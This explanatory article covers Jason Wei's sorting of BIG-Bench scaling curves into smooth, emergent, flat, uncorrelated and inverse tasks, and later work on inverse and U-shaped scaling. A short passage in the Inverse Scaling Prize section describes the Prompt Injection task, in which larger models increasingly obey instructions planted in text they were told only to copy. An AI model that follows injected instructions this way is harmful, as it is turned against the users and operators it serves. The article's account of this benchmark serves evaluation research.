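# Jason Wei's classification of scaling curves: smooth, emergent, flat and inverse

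## How Wei sorted the BIG-Bench tasks, and what each category means

Jason Wei's classification of scaling curves sorts test tasks by how language models' scores change as the models get bigger. On some tasks, scores rise steadily. On others, they stay at the level of random guessing and then jump. On the rest, they stay at that level throughout, fall, or show no relation to size. Wei and fifteen co-authors published the classification in 2022, in the appendix to a paper about the jumps, and Wei later used it in posts and talks about why language models work.

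Wei is an AI researcher who worked at Google Brain from 2020 to 2023 and then at OpenAI. He writes on his website that his work popularised "emergent phenomena", instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out reasoning steps before its answer. Wired reported that he would move to Meta's Superintelligence Lab, according to OODA Loop's *Meta reportedly scores two more high-profile OpenAI researchers*.

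### Scale, scaling curves and chance level

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. Researchers usually measure its scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOPs), or by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The two mostly rise together, so curves drawn against either have similar shapes. An exception is DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has a quarter of the parameters of the older Gopher but took about as much compute to train.

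A scaling curve plots performance on one task against scale, usually on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps multiply the scale by the same factor. Models come in only a handful of sizes, so each curve is a few points joined by lines. Wei sorted the tasks using curves from three families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3 (eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters), and Google's LaMDA (thirteen sizes, up to 137 billion) and PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion).

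Chance level is the score that random guessing gets. It is 25% for questions with four answer options, and close to zero when the model has to produce the answer itself, such as a sum.

The tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before the real question. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) illustrates this with a prompt that contains one film review labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review for the model to label. Because the models don't need to be retrained for each task, it is practical to test the same models on hundreds of tasks.

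Wei took the tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 tasks published in 2022. They range from sudoku to understanding fables, and the people who submitted each task attached keywords to it, such as "common sense" or "multilingual".

### Sources and procedure

The full task-by-task classification is in Appendix E of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues. Wei's post *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which later authors date to 2022, lists only the emergent tasks. In *Some intuitions about large language models*, an undated post from his time at OpenAI, Wei wrote that of 200 tasks, some improve smoothly, some suddenly and some not at all. The most compact version is a September 2024 slide from Wei's *Intuitions on language models*, with five small panels and a percentage for each pattern.

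Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand so that they could use the benchmark's keywords to check which types of task are more likely to be emergent. They called a task emergent if scores were near random up to some scale and substantially above random beyond it, without setting a numerical threshold. They conceded that "near-random" is subjective, but argued that any rule would be subjective in the same way. As a safeguard, two co-authors worked together and agreed with confidence on every task they labelled emergent.

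This is a weak safeguard because two people working together do not give independent opinions, so nobody can calculate how often they would have disagreed. The authors also report agreement only for the emergent label, and not for other distinctions, such as that between a smooth curve and one with no relation to scale. A numerical cut-off would also have been arbitrary, but anyone could have reapplied it. The authors published every label, so readers can at least dispute individual ones.

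A task's keywords did not clearly show whether it would be emergent. Analogical reasoning and word sense disambiguation were among the keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had a low share, which surprised the authors because some of the earliest known examples of emergence were arithmetic problems. The flat curves were easier to explain. Visual reasoning had the largest share of them, 8 of 13 tasks, and the models were built for text.

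### The five categories

On a smooth task ("smoothly increasing" in the paper), scores rise predictably with scale, so someone who saw only the smaller models' scores could make a fair guess at the larger models' scores. Unit conversion is one example.

An emergent curve is near chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it. A typical case is the task "modified arithmetic", which covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then jump at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA models jump at 68 billion.

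Wei's post lists 67 emergent BIG-Bench tasks and the model with which each first emerged. For 48 of them, that model was the largest in its family, so the evidence of a jump within the family is a single data point. GPT-3 has no size between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a gradual rise inside that gap would look the same as a sudden one. Size also doesn't always explain the jump. On 14 tasks, PaLM 62B beat chance while GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not, though both are larger and were trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that differences in training data and architecture may explain this, and they warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed.

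A curve is flat when no model tested does better than chance, as with the chess task "Checkmate in one". Wei and his coauthors call these tasks candidates for future emergence, though they allow that some abilities may never emerge. They had a precedent in Word in Context, a test outside BIG-Bench that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one example, even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers wondered whether the model's architecture was the cause. PaLM, which has a similar architecture, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

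A flat task can therefore become emergent when someone trains a bigger or better model. Every model before PaLM scored near random on 42 of the emergent tasks, so without PaLM the two annotators would have labeled 25 tasks emergent and 87 flat.

Some tasks, such as "Boolean expressions", are not correlated with scale. Models score above chance on them, but larger models do not consistently do better or worse. This label is the least informative because it covers quite different curves. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) later sorted 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and labelled such irregular curves nonmonotonic, noisy or trendless.

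On an inverse curve, performance gets worse as scale increases, as it does for "Movie recommendation". The other four inverse tasks all concern social bias, so worse scores on them mostly reflect prejudice and are weak evidence about skill. Some inverse curves turn upward again in still larger models and become U-shaped. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) still uses "emergent", "inverse" and "U-shaped" for irregular results on single tasks.

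Wei left eight tasks out of the five categories. Three had too few test questions, three had incomplete evaluations, and one had a negative score that the authors could not explain. The last was "arithmetic", which is discussed with the hard cases below.

### The counts

The appendix has no totals. The counts in this table are this reference's own, from the task names in each list.

| Category | Heading in the 2022 appendix | Tasks | Share of 202 | Slide of 2024 |
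|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Smoothly increasing | 58 | 28.7% | 29% |
| Emergent | Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA (25), emergent with PaLM (42) | 67 | 33.2% | 33% |
| Flat | Flat (no model better than random) | 45 | 22.3% | 22% |
| Not correlated with scale | Better than random and not correlated with scale | 27 | 13.4% | 13% |
| Inverse | Model gets worse with scale | 5 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| All five | | 202 | | |

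The shares match the slide exactly, and the number of tasks in the slide's title is 202, so Wei evidently left the eight leftover tasks out of the denominator. The counts also match the 40 tasks that Wei and colleagues say were not smooth, emergent or flat, since 27, 5 and 8 add up to 40.

The 2024 slide therefore uses data from 2022. Its 22% for flat tasks reflects what GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM could not do, and doesn't measure the limits of models from 2024 or 2026.

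Wei's title for the slide, "Real task distribution", is a bit strong, because the percentages depend on what volunteers happened to submit to BIG-Bench and how they divided it into tasks. For example, five of the 58 smooth tasks are variants of "simple arithmetic". Counting these as one task would lower the smooth share only from 29% to 27%, but other choices like this could have a larger effect. Emergent, the largest category, is ahead of smooth, the second largest, by nine tasks.

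### The list of 137

Wei's post has a larger number in its title because it draws on more than BIG-Bench. It consists of:

- 67 BIG-Bench tasks, the same ones as in the appendix
- 51 of the 57 topics in MMLU, a suite of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from anatomy to international law
- 7 single tasks from other papers, Word in Context among them
- 12 prompting and training methods

The list includes methods as well as tasks. A method counts as emergent if it has no effect on small models, or makes them perform worse, and helps only large ones. Chain-of-thought prompting is on the list for this reason, as is self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and picks the most common answer.

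The total depends on what counts as one item. MMLU contributes 51 items to the post, one per topic, but the summary table in the 2022 paper also lists GPT-3's average over all 57 topics as a single emergent ability. Wei opened the post by asking whether emergence is rare. The 137 examples show that it is not a freak result, but they can't show how common it is, because nobody listed the methods and single tasks that were not emergent. A rate has to come from the BIG-Bench tasks, of which 67 out of 202 were emergent.

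The two sources are easy to mix up. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) refers readers to the appendix of the 2022 paper for the list of 137, but the appendix has only the BIG-Bench part. The full list is in the post.

### Hard cases

"Arithmetic" is missing from the five categories because, according to the authors' note, it was "emergent at 1B", which fitted none of their headings. It meets their definition of emergent, but they described the earlier of their two emergent lists as tasks near random until LaMDA 137B or GPT-3 175B, and a jump at one billion parameters comes too soon for that. They did not apply this description consistently, since the list includes "modified arithmetic" and "hindu knowledge", which both emerged with GPT-3 at 13 billion. In practice, the label is a little narrower than its definition and closer to "emerged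 late". Adding "arithmetic" would give 68 emergent tasks out of 203, which is still about a third.

Other arithmetic tasks are spread across the categories in a way that makes sense. "Simple arithmetic" is smooth, "modified arithmetic" is emergent and "multistep arithmetic" is flat. A task's category can reflect how hard its questions are for the models tested, rather than anything about the skill itself.

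Sources disagree about "periodic elements", a task about identifying chemical elements. Wei's appendix lists it as smooth. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which mainly argues that the choice of metric creates emergence, prints the task's curve as a "published emergent ability" and cites the BIG-Bench paper for it. The BIG-Bench team measured "breakthroughness" with a formula that, as Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce it, divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the typical step from one model size to the next, so one large step among small ones gives a high value. According to Berti and colleagues, the team found high breakthroughness in periodic elements, figure of speech detection and modified arithmetic. Wei's appendix lists the last two as emergent. Berti and colleagues also count periodic elements among the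 tasks where the 2022 paper found a sharp jump, which is hard to reconcile with the appendix. Either the annotators saw something in the curve that the formula missed or they misfiled the task, but the appendix lists only task names, so readers can't tell which.

"Bbq lite" is inverse and "bbq lite json" is smooth, although both derive from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. The most likely explanation is that the two versions score different things. Wei and colleagues mention a BIG-Bench finding that bias on BBQ can grow with scale when the context is ambiguous. A model could become more biased on those questions and still get more answers right overall. If the scoring does differ, both labels are correct, but each applies only to its own version's score.

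TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, could be placed in three different categories. It is "not correlated with scale" in the appendix but emergent in the list of 137, where the evidence is Gopher at 280 billion parameters. The paper also cites the original finding that larger GPT-3 models were more likely to mimic human falsehoods, which would make it inverse. These results come from different model families, and Gopher was tested on a multiple-choice version.

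Small test sets also make the categories harder to tell apart. The "Logical args" task, which is on the emergent list, has only 32 questions, so one lucky answer raises the score by about three percentage points.

Lourie and colleagues found the same instability in newer data. They compared two studies that shared ten tasks and several training corpora, and three of the tasks showed clearly different trends between the studies. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in one study and followed a clean, predictable line in the other. The two set-ups differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in one study only because that study's models were too similar for the trend to show.

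## Why steady overall progress can hide jumps and plateaus on single tasks

Language models get better at predicting text at a very steady rate as they grow, yet Wei classified only 29% of the BIG-Bench tasks as improving steadily. Wei's explanation is that text prediction performance is an average over an enormous number of tasks, which can improve steadily even when performance on individual tasks does not.

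### The weighted-average argument

Cross-entropy loss measures how little probability a model gave to the correct text, so lower is better. Loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, and researchers have traced this pattern, known as a scaling law, over more than seven orders of magnitude. Wei points out that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute.

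The next premise is that predicting the next word involves many tasks. A model needs to know a fact to complete a sentence about the capital of Denmark, judge the reviewer's sentiment to complete a film review with "good" or "bad", and do arithmetic to complete a sum. Wei therefore treats overall loss as a weighted average of the losses on all these tasks. If someone sorted every word of the test text by the task it poses, each task's weight would be its share of the words. Wei acknowledges that real text is messier, because some words test only where commas go and some may be impossible to predict.

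The last step is arithmetic. Suppose the overall score is the average of two tasks with equal weight:

| | Grammar | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Larger model | 100 | 60 | 80 |

The average rises by 10 points because mathematics rises by 20 and grammar, already perfect, stays the same. Someone who saw only the average could not tell this case from one in which grammar went from 90 to 100 and mathematics from 50 to 60.

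A sudden jump in accuracy on one task would show up in an average of two tasks, but not in an average of millions. In the 2024 slides, Wei gives spatial reasoning an illustrative weight of one in a million. At that weight, a jump from 0 to 100% would raise overall accuracy by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. If thousands of such tasks jump at different scales, overall accuracy appears to rise steadily.

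The arithmetic is correct, but smooth overall progress is compatible both with jumps on single tasks and with smooth progress on every task. The evidence that tasks do jump has to come from the BIG-Bench curves, which mostly show accuracy or a similar score, whereas scaling laws describe loss. A model's loss on a task can fall while its accuracy stays at chance, so some of the jumps may come from the metric. This difference is harder to see in Wei's slides, where "overall accuracy" replaces the "overall loss" of the earlier post, although the scaling laws cited there are still about loss.

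### What Wei infers from emergence

Wei draws three implications:

1. Extrapolating the curves of smaller models does not predict emergence.
2. The people who train a model do not explicitly specify its emergent abilities.
3. Scaling has unlocked abilities before, so further scaling should unlock more.

The point about extrapolation follows almost directly from the definition. If every small model scores at chance, a line through their scores stays at chance. Extending that line therefore can't predict a later jump, though some other measurement might.

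Emergence has little to do with whether trainers specified a task. In pre-training, the only goal is to predict the next word, so trainers don't specify unit conversion either, yet performance on it improves smoothly. The claim that trainers don't specify tasks also fits recent models less well, because developers now add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks they choose.

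The expectation that further scaling will produce more abilities matters most for forecasting, but it doesn't follow from the curves, because a flat curve that is about to jump looks the same as one that will stay flat. In the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues were more careful. They asked whether further scaling could produce new abilities and gave reasons why it might not. Hardware limits could stop the scaling first, tasks far outside the training data might never improve, and an ability could emerge and then level off before it is good enough to use.

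The track record in 2022 gave decent support for expecting larger models to improve on flat tasks. Of the 87 tasks that were flat before PaLM, PaLM beat chance on 42. The 62-billion-parameter version was enough for 14 of these, while the other 28 needed the 540-billion-parameter version. Both versions trained on the same amount of text, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of model size, with the larger using nearly nine times the parameters and compute. Scale did improve results on those 28 tasks, though the evidence for each comes from a single large model. This is a reason to expect more gains from the next ninefold increase, but it isn't enough to predict which tasks will improve or how many.

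### Why "flat" is provisional

It is easy to read too much into a flat curve, as the Word in Context task shows. GPT-3 stayed at chance on it, as Chinchilla later did. GPT-3's developers suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, which reads only from left to right like GPT-3, succeeded with about eight times GPT-3's training compute. The redesign might also have worked, but it was unnecessary.

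GPT-3 did, however, score slightly above chance, at about 55%, on the development set when given several examples instead of one. This advantage did not seem to come from scale, and it disappeared on the official test set.

The fourteen tasks that emerged in PaLM 62B raise a different problem, because here the smaller model won. Wei and colleagues list what went into each model:

| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens, or word pieces) | Training compute (FLOPs) |
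|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| PaLM 62B | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |

PaLM 62B was trained on more than twice as much text as GPT-3, which might explain the gap between those two models. It doesn't explain the gap between PaLM 62B and LaMDA well, since LaMDA was trained on nearly as much text. Wei and colleagues suspect differences in data and design, including that PaLM's training text had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and that PaLM splits numbers into digits. Nobody tested these explanations separately, because retraining models of that size would have cost too much.

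One of the fourteen tasks, answering questions in Persian, is flat for GPT-3 and LaMDA but emergent for PaLM. The jump in performance required both PaLM's training data and a model of 62 billion parameters. A category therefore describes a task for a particular model family, and "a flat task" means one that is flat in the models tried so far.

Knowing a task's type helps little in predicting whether it will be emergent. Only two of the five BIG-Bench keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks were kinds of reasoning, and logical and causal reasoning did not stand out. Most keywords covered fewer than twenty tasks, so relabeling a few tasks could change the ranking.

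Flat tasks had more in common. Many shared keywords such as visual reasoning, computer code, long contexts, repeated interaction and problems with several steps. Wei and colleagues described these as weaknesses of large language models, though that description soon became outdated for computer code.

### What became of the flat tasks

Later in 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, including Wei, tested whether chain-of-thought prompting could solve some of the harder BIG-Bench tasks. The tasks they chose became the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), it consists of 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. At least three came from Wei's flat list: "formal fallacies", "navigate" and "tracking shuffled objects".

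Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the prompt, so if it raises a flat curve, part of the plateau came from how people prompted the model. Scale still mattered in the early results, since the method only beat ordinary prompting in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. The method is now mostly of historical interest because developers train reasoning models to work through steps without examples in the prompt.

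*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reported that by early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. Wei's argument is a reason to treat that average with care. If the 23 tasks count equally, a model could average above 90% while scoring at chance on four two-option tasks, provided it was perfect on the rest. But the paper also mentions near-perfect scores on many of the tasks, so a large part of the improvement was real at the level of single tasks.

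BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaced all 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with harder ones and summarised the results with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores more influence. For the 100 in grammar and 40 in mathematics above, the ordinary average is 70 and the harmonic mean is about 57. This makes a plateau on one task harder to miss. The best general-purpose model scored 9.8%, and the best model with special training in reasoning scored 44.8%.

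Small models still plateau on the new tasks. *ReSyn* (2026) reports that many of them score near chance, and that an instruction-tuned model did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer. Training on synthetic reasoning problems raised the score to 14.29%, about 27% higher than the instruction-tuned model's. That score is low, but the gain came from different training, not a larger model.

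The most striking change is on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, François Chollet's set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. In 2022 it was on the flat list. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an ARC Prize result from November 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, also runs a competition for offline systems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's best ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

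Scale is only part of the reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the preceding Astra model, credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. A competition entry is a clearer example because its model is close to GPT-3 in size. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model with 176 billion parameters and scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several agents write and test small programs that could solve a puzzle, and another component revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together. A larger parameter count clearly doesn't explain the result, but this isn't a controlled comparison with GPT-3, because models with similar parameter counts can differ in training compute.

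In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a model from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the public test puzzles of the original corpus. The model trains on the puzzles themselves, including the worked examples in the test puzzles, so it is a specialist rather than a general model like GPT-3. Its score still shows that the puzzles never required a huge model.

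The test set-up can affect a score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3, the next benchmark in the series, consists of games with no stated rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a set-up that raises its models' scores, but the ARC Prize Foundation's own tests also found a large effect. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning, both at "high" reasoning effort.

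Scores can also vary with reasoning time. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore plots scores against cost per task and shows a reasoning model as several connected points. Wei's categories did not allow for a single model having its own curve.

All of this fits Wei's expectation that models would learn to do flat tasks, but it doesn't establish that scale was the cause. It also covers only a few of the 45 flat tasks. These aren't a random sample, because researchers kept using the tasks that made good benchmarks, and developers had strong reason to work on those.

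### An independent sorting

Lourie and colleagues provide a check on Wei's picture with other models and another method. They took results on 46 tasks that Samir Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024, and asked whether each task's score followed a simple formula:

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

Here y is the task score, x measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, and a, b and c are constants. Of the 46 tasks, 18 (39%) fitted closely enough to count as predictable. The other 28 were inverse, nonmonotonic (changing direction), noisy, trendless or "breakthrough". A breakthrough curve is S-shaped and the nearest equivalent to Wei's emergent category.

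In one way, these plots are a more direct test of Wei's argument than the BIG-Bench curves, because their horizontal axis measures overall prediction. They show that as overall prediction improves, performance on most single tasks changes irregularly.

The choice of held-out text also affects the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, RedPajama and C4, on a reading task called CoQA. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner. When they measured it on programming code, the order reversed. The weighted-average argument helps explain this, because a different test text gives the underlying tasks different weights. There is therefore no single "overall loss" for performance on a task to follow.

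Some tasks also changed category between two experimental set-ups, as CommonsenseQA did. MMLU scores rose in both set-ups, but the curves differed in shape and noise. Simple errors can also cause such differences. One set-up used a wrong answer key for a test of social reasoning, and Lourie and colleagues left that test out of their analysis.

It is tempting to put their 39% next to Wei's 29% and conclude that scaling became more predictable. The two numbers are not comparable:

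- **Horizontal axis.** Wei used compute or parameters, and Lourie and colleagues used loss. Models with equal loss tend to perform alike even when their sizes differ, so plotting against loss removes some of the irregularity.
- **Models.** Wei's curves come from GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM. The later study used research models that Gadre and colleagues trained on several different collections of text.
- **Criterion.** Two people judged Wei's curves by eye, while Lourie and colleagues required a close fit to a formula. A curve that rises steadily but bends the wrong way could pass the first test and fail the second.

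The two studies also used different tasks, although both included some from BIG-Bench. Both found that only a minority of tasks improved predictably. Lourie and colleagues limit this finding to current practice, since better ways of measuring and fitting the curves might make more tasks predictable.

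## Inverse and U-shaped curves

Only five BIG-Bench tasks in Wei's count got worse with scale, but inverse curves matter despite being rare. They can mean that models are learning the wrong thing from training, so that a bigger model makes the problem worse, whereas a flat curve means that models haven't learned the skill yet.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, define inverse scaling as performance on a task getting worse while the training loss gets better. This can happen because developers train language models to predict human text and then use them for other purposes. Human text contains misconceptions, prejudice and faulty code, and a model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at continuing these. McKenzie and colleagues cite an earlier test of a model fine-tuned on Python, in which larger versions wrote more correct code overall but lost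 more accuracy when the prompt contained subtle bugs.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find more such tasks. Each entry included at least 300 questions, an argument that the task was important, and scaling plots for GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win with questions that showed inverse scaling only on GPT-3. They also had crowd workers answer a sample from each winning task, because an ordinary quiz with a reversed answer key would show inverse scaling too. The workers agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

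The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, in large part because no entrant made a strong enough case that failure on their task would do real-world harm.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for the eleven winners:

| Proposed cause | What larger models do | Winning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Follow memorised text instead of the prompt | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection |
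| Unwanted imitation | Copy a human error from the training text | Modus Tollens |
| Distractor task | Do an easier task that resembles the real one | Pattern Matching Suppression, NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown |
| Spurious few-shot | Pick up a misleading pattern from the solved examples | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra |

Memo Trap, for example, asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models are more likely to choose "fonder". NeQA inserts "not" into ordinary quiz questions, and larger models tend to answer as if the word weren't there. The causes overlap a good deal, since finishing the famous quote could also count as a distractor task.

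Training models to follow instructions doesn't reliably reduce inverse scaling. In the Resisting Correction task, a model has to copy a sentence exactly, including an error in it. Performance declined more strongly with scale in two series of models trained to follow instructions.

In the Prompt Injection task, the model must repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. In several model families, performance improved with model size and then got worse, which McKenzie and colleagues call inverted-U scaling. Their explanation is that the smallest models can't do the copying, mid-sized models can, and larger ones start obeying the planted instructions. Performance that has improved with size in every model tested so far can therefore still get worse in larger models.

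### The eleven tasks on PaLM

In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran the eleven tasks on four sizes of PaLM. The largest took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, roughly five times as many as any model in the contest. They kept the contest's prompts and scoring, which takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Authors' label |
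|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |
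| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |

The scores are percentages, except for Prompt Injection, where lower is better. Of the eleven tasks, six became U-shaped, one rose throughout ("smooth" in the 2022 classification) and four stayed inverse. Because the contest selected tasks for their falling curves, this proportion can't be used to estimate how common U-shapes are among tasks in general.

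The count took several versions to settle. The first version of the preprint, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022), used modified prompts, which the authors later replaced with the contest's own. In the second version, Wei accidentally swapped the 62B scores for NeQA and Hindsight Neglect. That error alone would have made NeQA look mildly inverse, with scores of 43.7, 46.3, 44.8 and 40.0.

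The count also depends on the prompt. According to an addendum to the preprint, ten of the eleven tasks were no longer inverse when the prompt included one solved example. Nine of those were U-shaped and one rose throughout.

### The distractor-task hypothesis

Wei and his coauthors suggest that each of the eleven tasks contains a true task and a distractor task, using "distractor" more broadly than McKenzie and colleagues do. Small models can do neither and score near chance. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, which pushes their scores below chance. Large models ignore the distractor and do the true task.

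Hindsight Neglect fits this best. Each question describes a bet and its outcome and asks whether taking the bet was the right decision. In one, a man has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The right answer is no, because the bet loses about $47 on average. The prompt also contains ten solved examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, so a model that judges each bet by its outcome would get all ten right and this one wrong.

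The 1B model scored 46.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The 8B model scored 20.0%. Guessing on 315 questions would almost never produce a score that low, so the model was probably following a wrong rule, such as judging by outcome. The 62B model scored 44.8%. Under the distractor account, it mixed right and wrong reasoning, but its score alone is also consistent with guessing. The 540B model scored 88.3%.

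Other tasks fit the hypothesis less well. It implies that small models score near chance, but the 1B model scored 92.6% on Resisting Correction and 71.5% on Redefine. A strong prior is a simpler explanation for Resisting Correction. Copying a sentence is easy until a model has learned enough about normal text that it tends to correct the sentence instead.

Wei and colleagues call their account speculative and did not test it. They note that measuring the distractor task separately would be an imperfect test, because the two tasks could also affect performance jointly. McKenzie and colleagues found it easier to expect a recovery on distractor and spurious few-shot tasks than on strong-prior tasks. In PaLM, however, the curves became U-shaped for two of the four distractor tasks and two of the four strong-prior tasks.

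### Redefine and the effect of the prompt

Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. One prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, so the answer is 4. Larger PaLM models increasingly answered 3. The authors then added one solved example to the prompt, first without and then with written reasoning:

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
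| One solved example | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Same example with reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

The same four models produce a falling, a level or a rising curve depending on the prompt. The rise is less impressive than it looks, because much of it comes from the 1B model doing worse with that prompt. At 540B, the solved example added 21 points and the reasoning only another 6, bringing the score to 71.4%, the same as the 1B model's score with the original prompt.

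Reasoning helped more on other tasks. The 540B model's score rose from 40.0% to 89.0% on NeQA and from 36.7% to 83.4% on Into the Unknown. But these gains required a handwritten worked example for each task. Adding only "Let's think step by step" clearly improved scores on just two tasks, and the 540B model's score on Redefine fell to 17.0%. With that prompt, the models often wrote no reasoning.

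The choice of example also affected the shape of the curve. On Pattern Matching Suppression, the 540B model scored 24.4% when each question had a randomly chosen example, and the curve became U-shaped. When every question had the same example, the model scored 0.2% and the curve stayed inverse.

The averaging problem from the BIG-Bench curves also appears within Redefine. The preprint splits an earlier version of the task into eight sub-tasks. Their average falls fairly gradually, from 82% to 79%, 69% and 48%. One sub-task, "÷ as digit", scored 100%, 98% and 99%, then fell to 29% at 540B. The average hides this sudden loss of an ability, which is the reverse of an emergent curve.

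### How much the U-shapes show

Each curve has only four points, and they are unevenly spaced. Training the 8B model took about 150 times as much compute as training the 1B model, while each later step increased compute only eight- or ninefold. The 1B model was also trained on 40 billion tokens of text, against 780 billion for the others, so the first step changes both model size and the amount of data.

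Performance on Hindsight Neglect, Modus Tollens and Resisting Correction falls only on that first step, so without the 1B model all three curves would only rise. Other model families also show declines on these tasks, so the left side of the U is probably real, but PaLM alone is weak evidence for it.

A curve plotted from four points can also miss further turns. McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic models at 15 stages of training. On Modus Tollens, accuracy flipped several times during training at every model size.

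On a U-shaped curve, the largest model may still score below the smallest. Only Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs end above where they began. NeQA and Memo Trap end below both their starting points and chance. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and say the tasks are not solved.

Modus Tollens also ends lower, at 76% after starting at 100%, but the starting score is misleading. The task asks whether a logical conclusion is correct, and the answer to every question is "Yes". A model can therefore score 100% by always saying yes, or zero by always saying no, without using any logic. The 540B model may well reason better than the 1B model despite its lower score. For the same reason, the near-perfect scores that all four sizes reached with written reasoning are weak evidence of valid logic. The task also distorts the average over the ten accuracy tasks, accounting for 10 of the 16 points lost between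 1B and 8B.

The labels are also somewhat arbitrary. The authors call Prompt Injection inverse, even though its loss falls from 2.2 to 1.7 at the last step. They don't say how large an improvement must be to count as an upturn. If this one counted, there would be seven U-shaped tasks and three inverse ones.

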